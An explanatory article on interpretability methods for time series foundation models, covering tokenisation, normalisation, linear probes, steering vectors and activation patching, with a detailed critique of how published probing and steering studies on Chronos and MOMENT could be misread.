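# Explaining how time series models work inside: what probing and circuit experiments have shown and would need to show

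## Time series models and the methods for examining their internals

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity in order of time, usually at even intervals, such as a city's electricity demand every hour, a shop's sales every week, or the voltage on a patient's chest every few milliseconds. People mostly use time series to make forecasts, and sometimes to assign labels, such as whether a heartbeat is normal. For decades, analysts usually fitted a small statistical model to each series separately. ARIMA, one of the best known, predicts the next value from recent values and recent errors, each with its own weight, so an analyst can see why it made a particular forecast by looking at the weights.

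Neural networks now do much of the work of forecasting time series, but nobody can tell how they do it by reading their weights. The newest kind is the time series foundation model, which developers train once on a large and mixed collection of series and which then forecasts new ones without further training. These models forecast well. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading ones on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. The best scored 0.456 on an error measure where repeating the last season scores 1 and a perfect forecast scores 0. How the models turn their inputs into forecasts is mostly unknown, and researchers have begun to investigate it in a small number of experiments.

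### One series through a transformer

An example input to a time series model is 512 hourly readings of electricity demand from an imaginary city, covering a little over 21 days. Demand averages 1,000 megawatts, ranging from 900 at night to 1,100 in the early evening. Most time series foundation models are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. They process these readings in similar ways internally, but differ more in how they take in the numbers and how they produce their output.

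The first step is scaling, because one model has to handle megawatts, heartbeats and shop sales. Instance normalisation subtracts the window's mean from every value and divides the result by the window's standard deviation. The mean here is 1,000 and the standard deviation about 71, so the evening peak enters the network as 1.41. After the last layer, the software reverses the operation to convert the forecast back to megawatts. The layers in between receive no information about the level of the series, so examining them cannot recover it.

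Developers prepare inputs in different ways, and the differences matter to anyone studying a model's internals. Meyer and colleagues' t0 models scale each value using the mean and spread of the series up to that moment, so the same 1,100-megawatt peak enters as slightly different numbers in the first and third weeks. They then apply an arcsinh function, which leaves small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones, so a spike ten standard deviations above the mean enters as about 3. Google's TimesFM-3 also removes a straight-line trend from strongly trending inputs, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026). A researcher looking for a "trend" feature in that model needs to know how much trend remained in the input after this step.

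Next the software cuts the scaled series into tokens, the units that a transformer works on. In one of the two main methods, used by Chronos-T5, the first version of Amazon's Chronos, each value becomes one token from a fixed vocabulary, as if it were a word. Chronos-T5 divides each value by the mean absolute value of the window, without subtracting anything, so that a zero stays a zero (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024, *Chronos*). It then rounds the result to one of 4,094 evenly spaced bins between −15 and +15. Two markers, one for padding and one for the end of the series, bring the vocabulary to 4,096 entries.

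For a series whose mean absolute value is *s*, neighbouring bins lie 30*s*/4,093 apart. That is 7.3 megawatts for the imaginary city, so its daily swing of 200 megawatts covers about 27 bins. Adding a constant industrial load of 9,000 megawatts leaves the daily swing unchanged but makes *s* ten times larger. Each bin is then 73 megawatts wide, and the whole daily cycle has to fit into three or four bins. The first layer therefore receives a coarse, stepped version of the cycle. An experimenter could easily mistake this effect of the tokeniser for a weakness of the network.

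Nearly all later models use patches instead. A patch is a short run of consecutive values, often 32, which a small input network converts into one vector. With patches of 32, the 512 hours become 16 tokens rather than 512. Each token covers 32 hours, so a single patch contains a full daily cycle, whereas a token in Chronos-T5 covers at most one hour. However, 32 is not a multiple of 24, so patches start at different times of day. If the first patch starts at midnight, the next two start at 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and the fourth starts at midnight again. The same evening peak therefore appears at three different positions within a patch, and the network has to treat all three as the same event to represent the time of day.

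From here on each token is a vector, 1,024 numbers long in the largest Chronos-T5 and 512 in t0-alpha, the smaller of Meyer and colleagues' two models. The layers move information between tokens by attention. Ahmed, Tripathi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers in Time-Series Analysis*, give the standard account. From each token's vector the layer computes a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v** by multiplying with three learned matrices. The output at token *i* is a weighted average of the value vectors,

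$$\mathbf{z}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where *d* is the length of the query vector and the softmax makes the weights positive and lets them sum to one. If the query at six in the evening matches the keys at six on earlier evenings, those hours dominate the average. A layer runs several such operations side by side, with separate matrices, and each is one attention head. In a decoder, attention runs only backwards to earlier tokens. In an encoder it runs both ways.

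After attention comes a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

$$H^{(\ell)} = H^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* (Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2026) gives the same additive rule for all five forecasters it examines, with an extra term for encoder-decoder models, whose decoder also attends to the encoder's output. The additive form makes much of the later work possible, because a researcher can subtract one head's contribution, or insert another, and then run the rest of the network.

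At its output, Chronos-T5 assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the series, and repeats until the forecast is long enough. A set of such paths shows the uncertainty. Most patch models instead produce quantiles for many hours at once, such as the value that demand should stay below one time in ten and the value it should stay below half the time. Because nothing is sampled, changing an activation in a quantile model changes the forecast by a definite amount, while in Chronos-T5 an experimenter has to average over samples to distinguish a small effect from the noise.

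### The models in use in late 2026

In *TimesFM-3*, Jain and Sen (2026) announced Google's third-generation model at the end of August, and it led GIFT-Eval in Meyer and colleagues' September comparison. Granite-PatchTST-FM came second and t0-beta third, followed by the largest Toto 2.0 model and TiRex-2. The top five scores are close, ranging from 0.456 to 0.478. Model size explains little of the difference, since Toto 2.0 has 2.45 billion parameters and TiRex-2 has 82.5 million. *Toto 2.0* (2026) keeps most of its predecessor's design but replaces the output stage with one that predicts quantiles, as most of the field has done.

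| Model | One token holds | Network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 | one value, as a bin | encoder and decoder | probabilities over bins |
| Chronos-Bolt | a patch of 16 | encoder and decoder | nine quantiles |
| MOMENT | a patch | encoder | reconstruction of hidden stretches |
| Moirai 1.1 | a patch, length varying with sampling frequency | encoder, attention over time and across series | a mixture of distributions |
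| Toto 1.0 | a patch of 32 | decoder, attention over time and across series | a mixture of Student-t distributions |
| TimesFM 2.5 | a patch of 32 | decoder | nine quantiles |
| Chronos-2 | a patch | encoder, attention over time and across series | quantiles |
| Toto 2.0 | a patch | decoder, attention over time and across series | nine quantiles |
| TiRex-2 | a patch | recurrent blocks over time, mixing across series | quantiles |
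| TimesFM-3 | a patch of 32 | decoder, attention over time and across series | nine quantiles |
| t0-alpha | a patch of 32 | decoder, attention over time and across series | five quantiles |

Moirai 1.1 and Toto 1.0 already had attention across series, and the Chronos and TimesFM families gained it with Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3. This attention lets a demand forecast use temperature or data from a neighbouring city, so a feature can enter one series' residual stream from another series.

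Most of the models whose internals researchers have examined are a generation older. Bao and colleagues studied Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.5, Toto 1.0 and Moirai 1.1. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) analysed MOMENT, Chronos and Moirai. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) examined only the largest Chronos-T5. Chronos-T5 appears in all three studies, but unlike the other models in the table, it uses tokens that each hold a single value. Findings about how it handles these tokens may not apply to a model whose tokens each cover more than a day of data.

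### Features, directions and the tools

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and output, especially the vectors in the residual stream. A temporal feature is a property of a signal over time that activations may represent, such as its trend, period, phase, a sudden shift in level or a change in variance.

Most of the tools rest on one assumption, which is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. On this view the vector at a token is roughly a sum,

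$$\mathbf{h} \approx a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots,$$

with one fixed direction **d** per feature and a coefficient *a* for how strongly that feature is present. Wiliński and colleagues adopt this as their definition of a linearly represented feature. It has a good record in language models. In time series there is an obvious place for it to break down, namely anything that goes round in a circle. Eleven at night and midnight are neighbours, but a single direction that ranks the hours from 0 to 23 puts them at opposite ends. Two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine of the hour's angle on the clock, lay the hours out on a circle and solve the problem. A researcher who looks for a single "hour" direction may therefore report that the phase is missing when all of it is there.

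A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a property of the input from the activations. Wiliński and colleagues fit a separate probe for every layer and token, choosing the direction along which the averages of two classes of series are farthest apart relative to the spread within each class. They took the approach from Marks and Tegmark, who had looked for a direction in language models that separates true statements from false ones.

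In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activations, which a probe only reads, and checks whether the output changes in the intended way. Wiliński and colleagues run sinusoids and non-periodic lines through the model, take the median activation of each group, and use the difference between the medians as the steering vector **S**. During a forecast, they replace the activation **h** with **h** + λ**S**, setting the strength λ by hand. Zou and colleagues had used similar directions in 2023 to make language models more or less honest.

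Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with an average, and measures how much worse the model performs. Michel, Levy and Neubig popularized it for attention heads in 2019 by removing a large share of the heads from language-processing transformers with little loss in performance. Zeroing is more likely than averaging to overstate a head's importance. If the head's output is never near zero, zeroing it gives later layers inputs unlike any from training, and the drop in performance then reflects both the lost information and the unfamiliar input. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because later heads in language models can make up for a missing one, as McGrath and colleagues found in 2023.

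Activation patching disrupts the model less. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies the activations at one place in the model from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second output moves towards the first. Both sets of activations come from real inputs, which avoids the most unnatural internal states. Vig and colleagues used this method in 2020 to trace gender bias in language models, and Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to find where GPT models store facts.

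Examining individual neurons rarely explains how a network works, because of superposition. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it gives them overlapping directions and few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 in very small artificial networks. Superposition causes interference, because increasing one feature changes the measured value of every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

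A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. In Mishra's version the computation for an activation **x** is

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}},\,k\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

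TopK keeps the *k* largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Mishra's dictionary has 8,192 entries, called latents, for a vector of 1,024 numbers, and at most 64 of them can be active at once. Training rewards the autoencoder only for reconstructing **x** under that limit, so a latent need not mean anything. A researcher names the latents afterwards ("seasonality", "level shift up") by comparing when each one is active with what the input was doing. Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. brought the method to language models in 2023.

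A circuit is a set of components and connections that carry out an identified computation. Olah and colleagues gave the word this meaning in 2020 in work on image classifiers. The standard example in language models is a circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small, in which about two dozen attention heads determine which of two names should end a sentence.

### What a saliency map leaves out

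Older methods for explaining time series models relate a model's inputs to its outputs without examining the computation in between. A saliency map scores each time step in the input by its influence on the output, usually measured by how much the output changes when that step changes slightly. Mishra lists saliency maps, along with perturbation and counterfactual methods, as what the field relied on before anyone examined the models' internals.

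Suppose a saliency map for tomorrow's six o'clock forecast highlights six o'clock on each of the last few evenings. At least three different computations would produce this map. The model might average the values from exactly 24, 48 and 72 steps back. It might estimate the amplitude and phase of a wave and extend the wave. Or it might search the past for a stretch that resembles the last few hours and repeat what came next, which is called context parroting and which Bao and colleagues attribute to particular attention heads. The map correctly marks which hours mattered in all three cases, but it does not distinguish between them. The three computations would give different forecasts if the series did something unusual, for instance if yesterday's peak came four hours late.

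An explanation of a model's internals has to describe how the model computes the forecast from the influential hours. This is a much stronger claim than identifying those hours, and it can be wrong in more ways.

### Five questions for any experiment

The tools above support different claims, and papers do not always keep the claims apart. Five questions separate them:

1. Can the feature be read out of the activations?
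2. Does the model compute the feature, or was it already plain in the input?
3. Does the output depend on it?
4. Is the path from input to output located?
5. Does the account predict the model's behaviour on new inputs?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The example of the imaginary city's daily cycle shows what a yes to each would require.

To test whether a 24-step cycle can be read out of a model's activations, a researcher generates many hourly series, half with the cycle and half without, and varies their phase, amplitude and noise. The researcher then trains a linear probe on the activations to tell the two groups apart. The test succeeds if the probe also separates series it was not trained on. This result takes the least work to obtain, and researchers have obtained it often.

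A probe that distinguishes series with a daily cycle from flat ones may be using information that was already in the input rather than something the network computed. For example, averaging the embeddings of all the Chronos-T5 tokens in a window gives something close to a histogram of the values, and a wave has a different histogram from a flat line. A probe could succeed using that difference alone, without any information about the period. One control is to shuffle the hours, which keeps the histogram but destroys the cycle. Another is to run the same probe on a network with random weights.

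The fair baseline for a probe is the best simple statistic of the raw input. If daily cycles start at random hours, the waves cancel in the average and a linear probe on the raw values finds nothing. The signal's autocorrelation (its correlation with its own earlier values) still reveals the cycle, because it is high at a lag of 24 hours. The linear probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the network computed anything complex. The interpretation also depends on how the model divides the series into tokens. In a model with 32-hour patches, the input stage alone could detect the cycle, while in Chronos-T5 any information a single token's vector holds about other hours must have come through attention.

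To test whether the output depends on the cycle's direction, the researcher removes that direction from the residual stream and runs the forecast. If the forecast loses its cycle but keeps its level and trend, the output depends on that direction. If the whole forecast breaks down, the test shows only that the removal damaged the model. Steering is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding a large enough "cycle" vector may produce waves in the forecast by a route that the model never uses on ordinary data.

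There is also a test from the outside. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, strengthen one structural feature of a real series, seasonality among them, and compare the change in the forecast, Δŷ, with the change in the true continuation, Δy:

$$\text{NRMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_r(\Delta\hat{y}_r-\Delta y_r)^2}{\sum_r(\Delta y_r)^2}}.$$

Suppose the city's daily swing grows by half. A forecast that matches this change exactly scores 0, one that makes half the adjustment scores 0.5, and one that ignores the change scores 1. The score measures whether the forecast follows the cycle in the *input*, but not which internal representation carries it. Normalisation can also produce a good score even if the model's layers don't respond to the change. If the series is a clean wave, dividing by the window's spread gives the layers the same numbers before and after the change,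 and rescaling the output produces the larger swing. Zhang and colleagues start from real series, where noise and trends alongside the cycle make it harder to score well this way.

Activation patching can help locate the path from earlier evenings to the forecast peak. A good pair of inputs is a city's electricity load and the same series with the whole daily cycle shifted six hours later. Over three weeks the two have almost the same mean and spread, so normalisation treats them nearly alike and they differ mainly in phase. The researcher copies activations from the shifted run into the original, one layer and one token at a time, and records which copies move the forecast peak by six hours. To locate the path, the researcher would need to identify the heads that bring in the earlier evenings, the layers that combine them, and the output stage that turns the result into megawatts, and then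 show that cutting the connections between them stops the effect. This requires much more evidence than a list of important layers.

*Predicting new cases.* An account of how a model works can be tested on inputs that nobody used in finding it. The researcher writes down the forecasts that the account implies, runs the model, and scores the difference. For example, the account might be that one head copies the value from 24 steps back. If six hours are deleted from the day before yesterday, the rhythm jumps and then continues at its new phase for more than a day. A copying head produces a forecast in the new rhythm, while a model that fits one wave to all three weeks stays close to the old one. If quarter-hourly readings replace the hourly ones, the day is 96 steps long. A head fixed at 24 steps then copies from six hours ago and gets the evening badly wrong, whereas a head that searches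 for matching stretches still finds them. Zhang and colleagues' formula could also score these tests, with the account's predicted change in place of the true one.

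## Linear probes and steering in Chronos and MOMENT

Researchers who want to know which temporal features a model represents usually start with artificial series, because they can set the trend and the period themselves. Wiliński and colleagues generated two kinds. One is a straight line, *y(t) = mt + b*, with slope *m* and starting level *b*, which is a constant when *m* is zero. The other adds a wave to the line, with amplitude *a* and a period of *P* time steps:

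$$y(t)=mt+b+a\sin(2\pi t/P).$$

These series were run through MOMENT-Large, and the residual stream was recorded after each of its 24 layers. Probes at each layer and token were trained to distinguish one class from another, such as constants from sinusoids. One more probe per layer used the average over all tokens.

To compare places in the network they used Fisher's linear discriminant ratio,

$$\mathrm{LDR}=\frac{(\mu_s-\mu_c)^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_c^2}.$$

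Here μ is the mean activation of the series that the probe labelled sinusoidal (*s*) or constant (*c*), and σ² is the variance within each group. Two groups whose means lie 3 apart, each with a variance of 1, score 4.5. Wiliński and colleagues then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Their heat maps therefore show where in the network the classes separate best, but not whether they separate perfectly there or only slightly better than elsewhere.

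In these maps, the classes separate at particular layers rather than throughout the network. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Unveiling and Manipulating Concepts in Time Series Foundation Models* (Wiliński and colleagues, 2024), found that separation peaked in the middle layers. Distinguishing constants from sinusoids required the whole series, while distinguishing rising lines from falling ones required only the first and last patches. The workshop paper found no particular place where the network distinguishes amplitudes, and suggested that normalisation might be the reason.

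### What normalisation leaves of a straight line

Normalisation explains more of these maps than the missing amplitude. Take a noiseless line *x_t = mt + b* over a window whose time steps have mean *t̄* and standard deviation *s_t*. The line's own mean is *mt̄ + b* and its standard deviation is |*m*|*s_t*, so MOMENT's instance normalisation produces

$$\frac{x_t-\bar{x}}{s_x}=\frac{m(t-\bar t)}{|m|\,s_t}=\mathrm{sign}(m)\,\frac{t-\bar t}{s_t}.$$

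The level *b* is gone, and only the sign of the slope remains. The network receives the same 512 numbers, running from −1.73 to 1.73, whether a city's demand climbs by one megawatt an hour or by fifty. For any falling line, it receives the same numbers in reverse order.

After normalisation, every rising line is near −1.73 at the first patch and every falling line is near 1.73. Both are near zero in the middle of the window and far apart again at the last patch. Wiliński and colleagues found the difference between rising and falling trends at these same two end patches. A probe on the normalised input alone, without the network, would also detect it there.

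The parameter ranges in the study's appendix are a larger problem. Plain sinusoids always have an amplitude of 50, a period of 128 and no phase term, so they differ only in their offset *b*, which varies between −30 and 30. Constants also differ only in their offset. Normalisation removes the offset, so every constant enters MOMENT as a row of zeros and every sinusoid as the same wave. A probe trained on thousands of these series is therefore comparing only two distinct inputs. The variance within each class is zero apart from rounding error, so the discriminant ratio, which divides by that variance, is not meaningful. One of the study's figures shows sinusoids with several frequencies, so some experiments may have used wider ranges. But with the published ranges, the constant-against-sinusoid map can't show that MOMENT has a general feature for periodicity.

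Chronos-T5 divides each series by its mean absolute value and subtracts nothing, so it keeps more of the variety in the synthetic data. A constant series becomes all +1 or all −1 depending on its sign, and a sinusoid keeps its offset relative to its amplitude. The same dataset is therefore a more varied test for Chronos-T5 than for MOMENT.

### Probes for numbers instead of classes

In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) trained linear probes to predict the number used to generate each series, such as its slope, which is harder than sorting series into two classes. They tested seven concepts in both Chronos and MOMENT, most of them with noise and randomly drawn parameters. For each layer, they pooled the tokens into one vector per series, trained a probe on 80% of the series, and measured its mean squared error on the rest.

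The last column of this table gives the simplest calculation that would recover each number from the raw values, which is the baseline a probe has to beat.

| Concept | Numbers to predict | Simplest calculation on the raw window |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | slope | a weighted sum of the values |
| Random walk | drift per step | last value minus first, divided by the length |
| Level shift | size and time of the jump | the difference between averages before and after |
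| AR(1), where each value is a fraction φ of the last plus noise | φ | the correlation between neighbouring values |
| Variance shift | time of the change | averages of squared values before and after |
| Sum of sinusoids | frequencies | the power at each frequency |
| Time-warped sinusoid | base frequency | the power at each frequency, after undoing the warp |

Probes recovered most concepts early, typically by the second layer, after which the error levelled off. Errors were low for the AR(1) coefficient, the trend slope and the level shift. Error for the variance shift kept falling with depth. Sums of sinusoids and time-warped sinusoids had the highest errors, and both appeared as broken or tangled shapes in two-dimensional plots of the activations made with UMAP, a method for reducing high-dimensional data to fewer dimensions. Chronos had lower errors than MOMENT on every concept.

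The paper interprets this as a hierarchy in which early layers hold simple local structure and later layers refine complex patterns. But the order also roughly follows the table's last column. A trend needs only a weighted sum and an AR(1) coefficient needs only comparisons between neighbouring values, whereas a frequency needs comparisons between values at many different distances. An untrained network might show much the same order, because some quantities are easier to extract from a series than others.

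Trend is the clearest case. The least-squares estimate of a slope is

$$\hat m=\frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)\,x_t}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2},$$

which multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It is a linear function of the window. MOMENT's input stage is linear as well, and it turns each patch into a vector with many more numbers than the patch has values, so even with random weights it would lose nothing. A linear probe that had all the patch vectors could undo the embedding and compute the slope exactly. A probe on the average of the patch vectors can still do it, since the average patch of a rising series also rises. With 16 patches its standard error is 16 times larger, but no layer of the transformer has had to do anything.

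Pandey and colleagues standardised each trend series before passing it to the models, and here the noise matters. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the slope survives only in the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{m\,s_t}{\sqrt{m^2s_t^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

If the imaginary city has noise of 10 megawatts and a 512-hour window, so that *s_t* is about 148, a climb of 0.1 megawatts an hour gives ρ = 0.83, a climb of 1 gives 0.998, and a climb of 2 gives 0.999. Doubling the slope from 1 to 2 barely changes the standardised slope, but it halves the standardised noise, from 0.068 to 0.034. A model could work out the original slope from that noise if σ were available to it. However, measuring noise requires squaring the values, which a linear probe on the raw values cannot do. An experiment with steep slopes and known noise would therefore be a much harder test of the network than one with shallow slopes.

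The AR(1) coefficient φ provides better evidence of computation inside the network. For any φ, a series and the same series with its signs flipped are equally likely, so a weighted sum of the raw values averages to zero whatever φ is, and a linear probe on the raw window learns nothing about φ. If a linear probe finds φ in the activations, the network must have transformed the series nonlinearly. Trend in Chronos-T5 is a similar case. If pooling means plain averaging, the model's pooled input embeddings are close to a histogram of the values, and a standardised rising line has the same histogram as a falling one. The sign of the slope can enter the pooled vector only after attention has combined values with their positions, which fits the drop in probe error that Pandey and colleagues saw after the first layer. Attention with random weights also combines values with positions, so this evidence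 doesn't show that training taught the model anything about trends.

The high errors on frequencies don't show that the models don't represent them, either. Suppose each token holds a wave's current phase as a cosine and a sine. Both values average to zero over whole cycles, so mean pooling would erase this feature before the probe reads it. If a series is the sum of sinusoids with frequencies 0.1 and 0.3, neither frequency is the "first", and unless the experimenter sorts them, the best a probe can do is predict their average for both. Mean squared error also depends on the parameter's units, so the errors for a time step and a frequency aren't comparable until one divides each by the variance of its target. Pandey and colleagues define the error without this division in their methods section.

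### Do embeddings add up?

Real series combine several features, so Pandey and colleagues also built mixtures. They report in the abstract that probes do worse on mixtures, "revealing interference between concepts", but in the results section they report that embeddings add almost linearly. The sum of two concepts' embeddings is close to the embedding of their mixture, with cosine similarities near 1 in most layers. Only the pairing of sinusoids with a level shift was a clear exception.

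Cosine similarity can come out near 1 for a reason that has nothing to do with concepts. Write each embedding as **c** + **d**, where **c** is a component that all series share and **d** is what distinguishes one series from another. Suppose the three **d** vectors are perpendicular to **c** and to each other, which means that the mixture has nothing in common with its two ingredients. If each **d** is *r* times as long as **c**, then

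$$\cos(\mathbf e_1+\mathbf e_2,\ \mathbf e_3)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+r^2/2)(1+r^2)}}.$$

For *r* = 0.1 this cosine is 0.993, so the embeddings look almost perfectly additive even though the part that differs between series doesn't add at all. Subtracting the average embedding of all series first would bring the cosine down to 0 in this example. A simpler control is to compare the sum with the wrong mixture, such as the summed embeddings of a trend and an AR(1) series against the embedding of a level shift mixed with a random walk. If that also scores 0.99, the original score is not evidence of additivity.

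Pandey and colleagues also measured relative distance, which is more useful. It is the distance between the sum and the mixture's embedding, divided by the length of an embedding. It would be 0 if the embeddings added exactly, and about 1 in the example.

Probes can fail on mixtures even if the concepts' embeddings add exactly. A trend probe takes the dot product of the embedding with a fixed vector **w**. If the mixture's embedding is **e**₁ + **e**₂, where **e**₁ is the trend's embedding and **e**₂ is the other concept's, the probe returns its usual reading for the trend plus an error of **w**·**e**₂. So the two findings could both be true, provided that **e**₂ has a component along **w**.

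The way the mixtures were made could also explain some of the worse probe results. One kind of mixture is the sum of two standardised series. If the two are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so after MOMENT normalises it, the trend is 71% as strong as in the series the probe was trained on. In the other kind, a piece of one series replaces the middle of another, with offsets that keep the joins continuous. If a level shift falls in the replaced part, the offsets cancel it and leave no jump for the probe to detect. The replaced part covers 40% of the window on average, so if jumps can occur anywhere, this would happen in about four out of ten series, and even a perfect model would fail on them.

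### Controls for a probe

Probing experiments should include two baselines on the raw input. One is a linear probe, and the other is a probe that receives the right simple statistic, such as the correlation between neighbouring values for an AR(1) series. If the probe on the activations does no better than the second baseline, the network has at most preserved a feature that was already easy to compute from the input.

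The control with random weights measures how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the tokeniser, the pooling and the large number of random nonlinear combinations in the network. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, ran this control on seven models, including three sizes of MOMENT. They froze each model, trained four kinds of classifier on its activations, and tested them on up to 27 real multichannel datasets. They then repeated the experiment with five random initialisations of each model.

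Pretrained MOMENT-Large reached an average accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 68.4% for the same network with random weights. Across all seven models, pretraining added an average of 2.6 percentage points, and only NuTime showed a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple tests. The effect varied widely between datasets. For MOMENT-Large, pretraining raised accuracy from 51% to 69% on EigenWorms but lowered it from 52% to 30% on HandMovementDirection. The classifiers predicted class labels rather than temporal features like slope or period, so the study doesn't settle what MOMENT's activations encode about trends. It does show how accurate a classifier can be on activations from an untrained network, which means a probe's accuracy says little without that comparison.

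*When, Not How Much* (2026), a study of how well foundation models handle sparse events, uses both randomised models and raw inputs as baselines. On a web-traffic dataset, a probe made of boosted decision trees scored 0.089 on the pretrained Toto 2.0 model's activations and 0.123 on those of a randomised copy. A similar tree model scored 0.177 on the raw inputs. Here, both the network and its training made the information harder to extract. In the same comparison, Chronos-2 beat its randomised copy on all four datasets, so the effect of training can differ between models.

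A probe can also learn the task by itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this in language models. They gave each word a random label, trained a probe to predict the labels, and compared its accuracy with that of the same kind of probe on a real property such as part of speech. The model cannot have learned the random labels, so a probe that predicts them well has memorised them, and a high score from such a probe on the real property is weak evidence that the model represents it. For time series, one could divide periods into 20 narrow bands and give each band a random number, the same in training and test series. If a probe predicts these numbers about as well as it predicts the period, it is flexible enough to fit almost any function of the period.

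These controls matter even more for probes on one long recording, where two slowly drifting signals often correlate by chance. Independently generated series avoid that problem.

### Adding a sinusoid's activations to a flat line

Even a probe that passed every control would not show whether the output depends on the feature. Wiliński and colleagues addressed this with their steering vector **S**, the median activations for the sinusoids minus those for the constants. They computed **S** separately for each layer and token. Then, while the model processed a constant series, they multiplied **S** by a strength λ and added it at every layer and token.

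With a steering strength of λ = 1, MOMENT's reconstruction of the flat line turned into a wave. Chronos, steered in its encoder, needed a λ of about 0.1. A vector from rising lines produced a rising output, and blending it with the wave vector produced a rising wave. Strengths below 0.1 often had no visible effect, and strengths above 2 could give meaningless output. Changing a single token was not enough to steer the output. Steering vectors computed from mean activations worked as well as those computed from medians.

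The steered outputs look convincing, but the arithmetic at λ = 1 shows how little they may prove. If every constant enters MOMENT as a row of zeros, a constant's activations **h** are the same as the constants' median **M**_c. Then

$$\mathbf h+\lambda\mathbf S=\mathbf M_c+(\mathbf M_s-\mathbf M_c)=\mathbf M_s .$$

After the first layer, the flat line's activations are therefore exactly those of a sinusoid, and the rest of the network would produce a sinusoid without further intervention. The actual procedure intervenes again at the second layer, pushing the activations past the sinusoid's to 2**M**_s − **M**_c. Because MOMENT learned to reconstruct its input, it is expected to output a wave when it has a wave's activations. The agreement between means and medians also fits this reading, because the mean and median of identical vectors are the same.

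The smaller steering strength for Chronos may still produce a large change, because whatever the procedure adds to the residual stream at one layer carries over to the next. In a 24-layer encoder, adding 0.1 times the difference between the classes at every layer gives a total of 2.4 times that difference, if the directions stay similar from layer to layer and no layer counteracts them.

It is also unclear what the vector **S** encodes. If all the sinusoids have the same period and starting phase, it describes one particular wave. With random phases, the parts of the activations that depend on phase would largely cancel in the median, and what remained would have to represent something like the presence of a cycle. If adding that remainder to the activations for a flat line still produced waves, the model would have a direction for periodicity. If the output stayed flat, the original vector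 would have worked by encoding a particular wave.

Wiliński and colleagues ran only one test on real data, using ECG5000, a collection of heartbeats labelled normal or abnormal. They combined MOMENT with a support vector machine, a standard classifier. The combination labelled 30 normal beats correctly, then labelled all 30 abnormal after steering from normal towards abnormal. Real heartbeats vary, so the classes don't collapse to single points. However, if the classifier reads MOMENT's activations and steering adds the difference between the classes to those same activations, the labels ought to flip. This would follow from where the two classes lie in activation space, without any understanding of heartbeats. A stronger test would turn the steered activations back into voltage traces and have a cardiologist, or a classifier trained on raw traces, label them.

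Three controls would show whether steering finds a feature that the model uses.

- *Random vectors of equal norm.* At each layer and token, the experimenter replaces **S** with a random vector of the same length. In 1,024 dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to **S**, so if it also produces waves, any large disturbance will do. The difference between two other classes is a harder comparison, because it points in a direction that real inputs produce.
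- *One layer at a time.* Steering everywhere can't reveal where the model uses the feature, and it writes in by hand what later layers would otherwise have to compute.
- *Unlike inputs.* The imaginary city's demand already has a daily cycle. A true trend vector should make the forecast climb and leave the evening peak at the same hour and height. A vector that overwrites the activations would damage the peak, and a flat line has nothing to damage.

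Researchers have already used stricter comparisons of this kind with activation patching. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) copies activations into TimesFM 2.5 from series that follow the same rule as the target, series that follow the opposite rule, or series with a shuffled history. Same-rule activations gave lower forecast error than opposite-rule activations in all 324 comparisons between the two. An arbitrary disturbance of similar size would be unlikely to produce that difference.

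### Steering at one layer, and models that barely respond

*SteerCast* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to improve real forecasts, which is harder than adding a wave to a flat line. For each training window, it runs the model twice, once with the true continuation attached and once with the model's own forecast attached, and stores the difference in activations. To forecast a new series, it finds the most similar training windows and adds the average of their stored differences to the model's activations. On ETTh1, a dataset of electricity transformer readings, the Time-MoE model had a mean squared error of 0.407 without steering. Steering all layers reduced the error to 0.394, while steering only the first, middle or last layer reduced it to 0.403, 0.406 and 0.402. The smallest steering strength plotted worked best, and strengths five or ten times larger made the forecasts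 much worse, so steering that improves a forecast may be far weaker than steering that visibly changes its shape.

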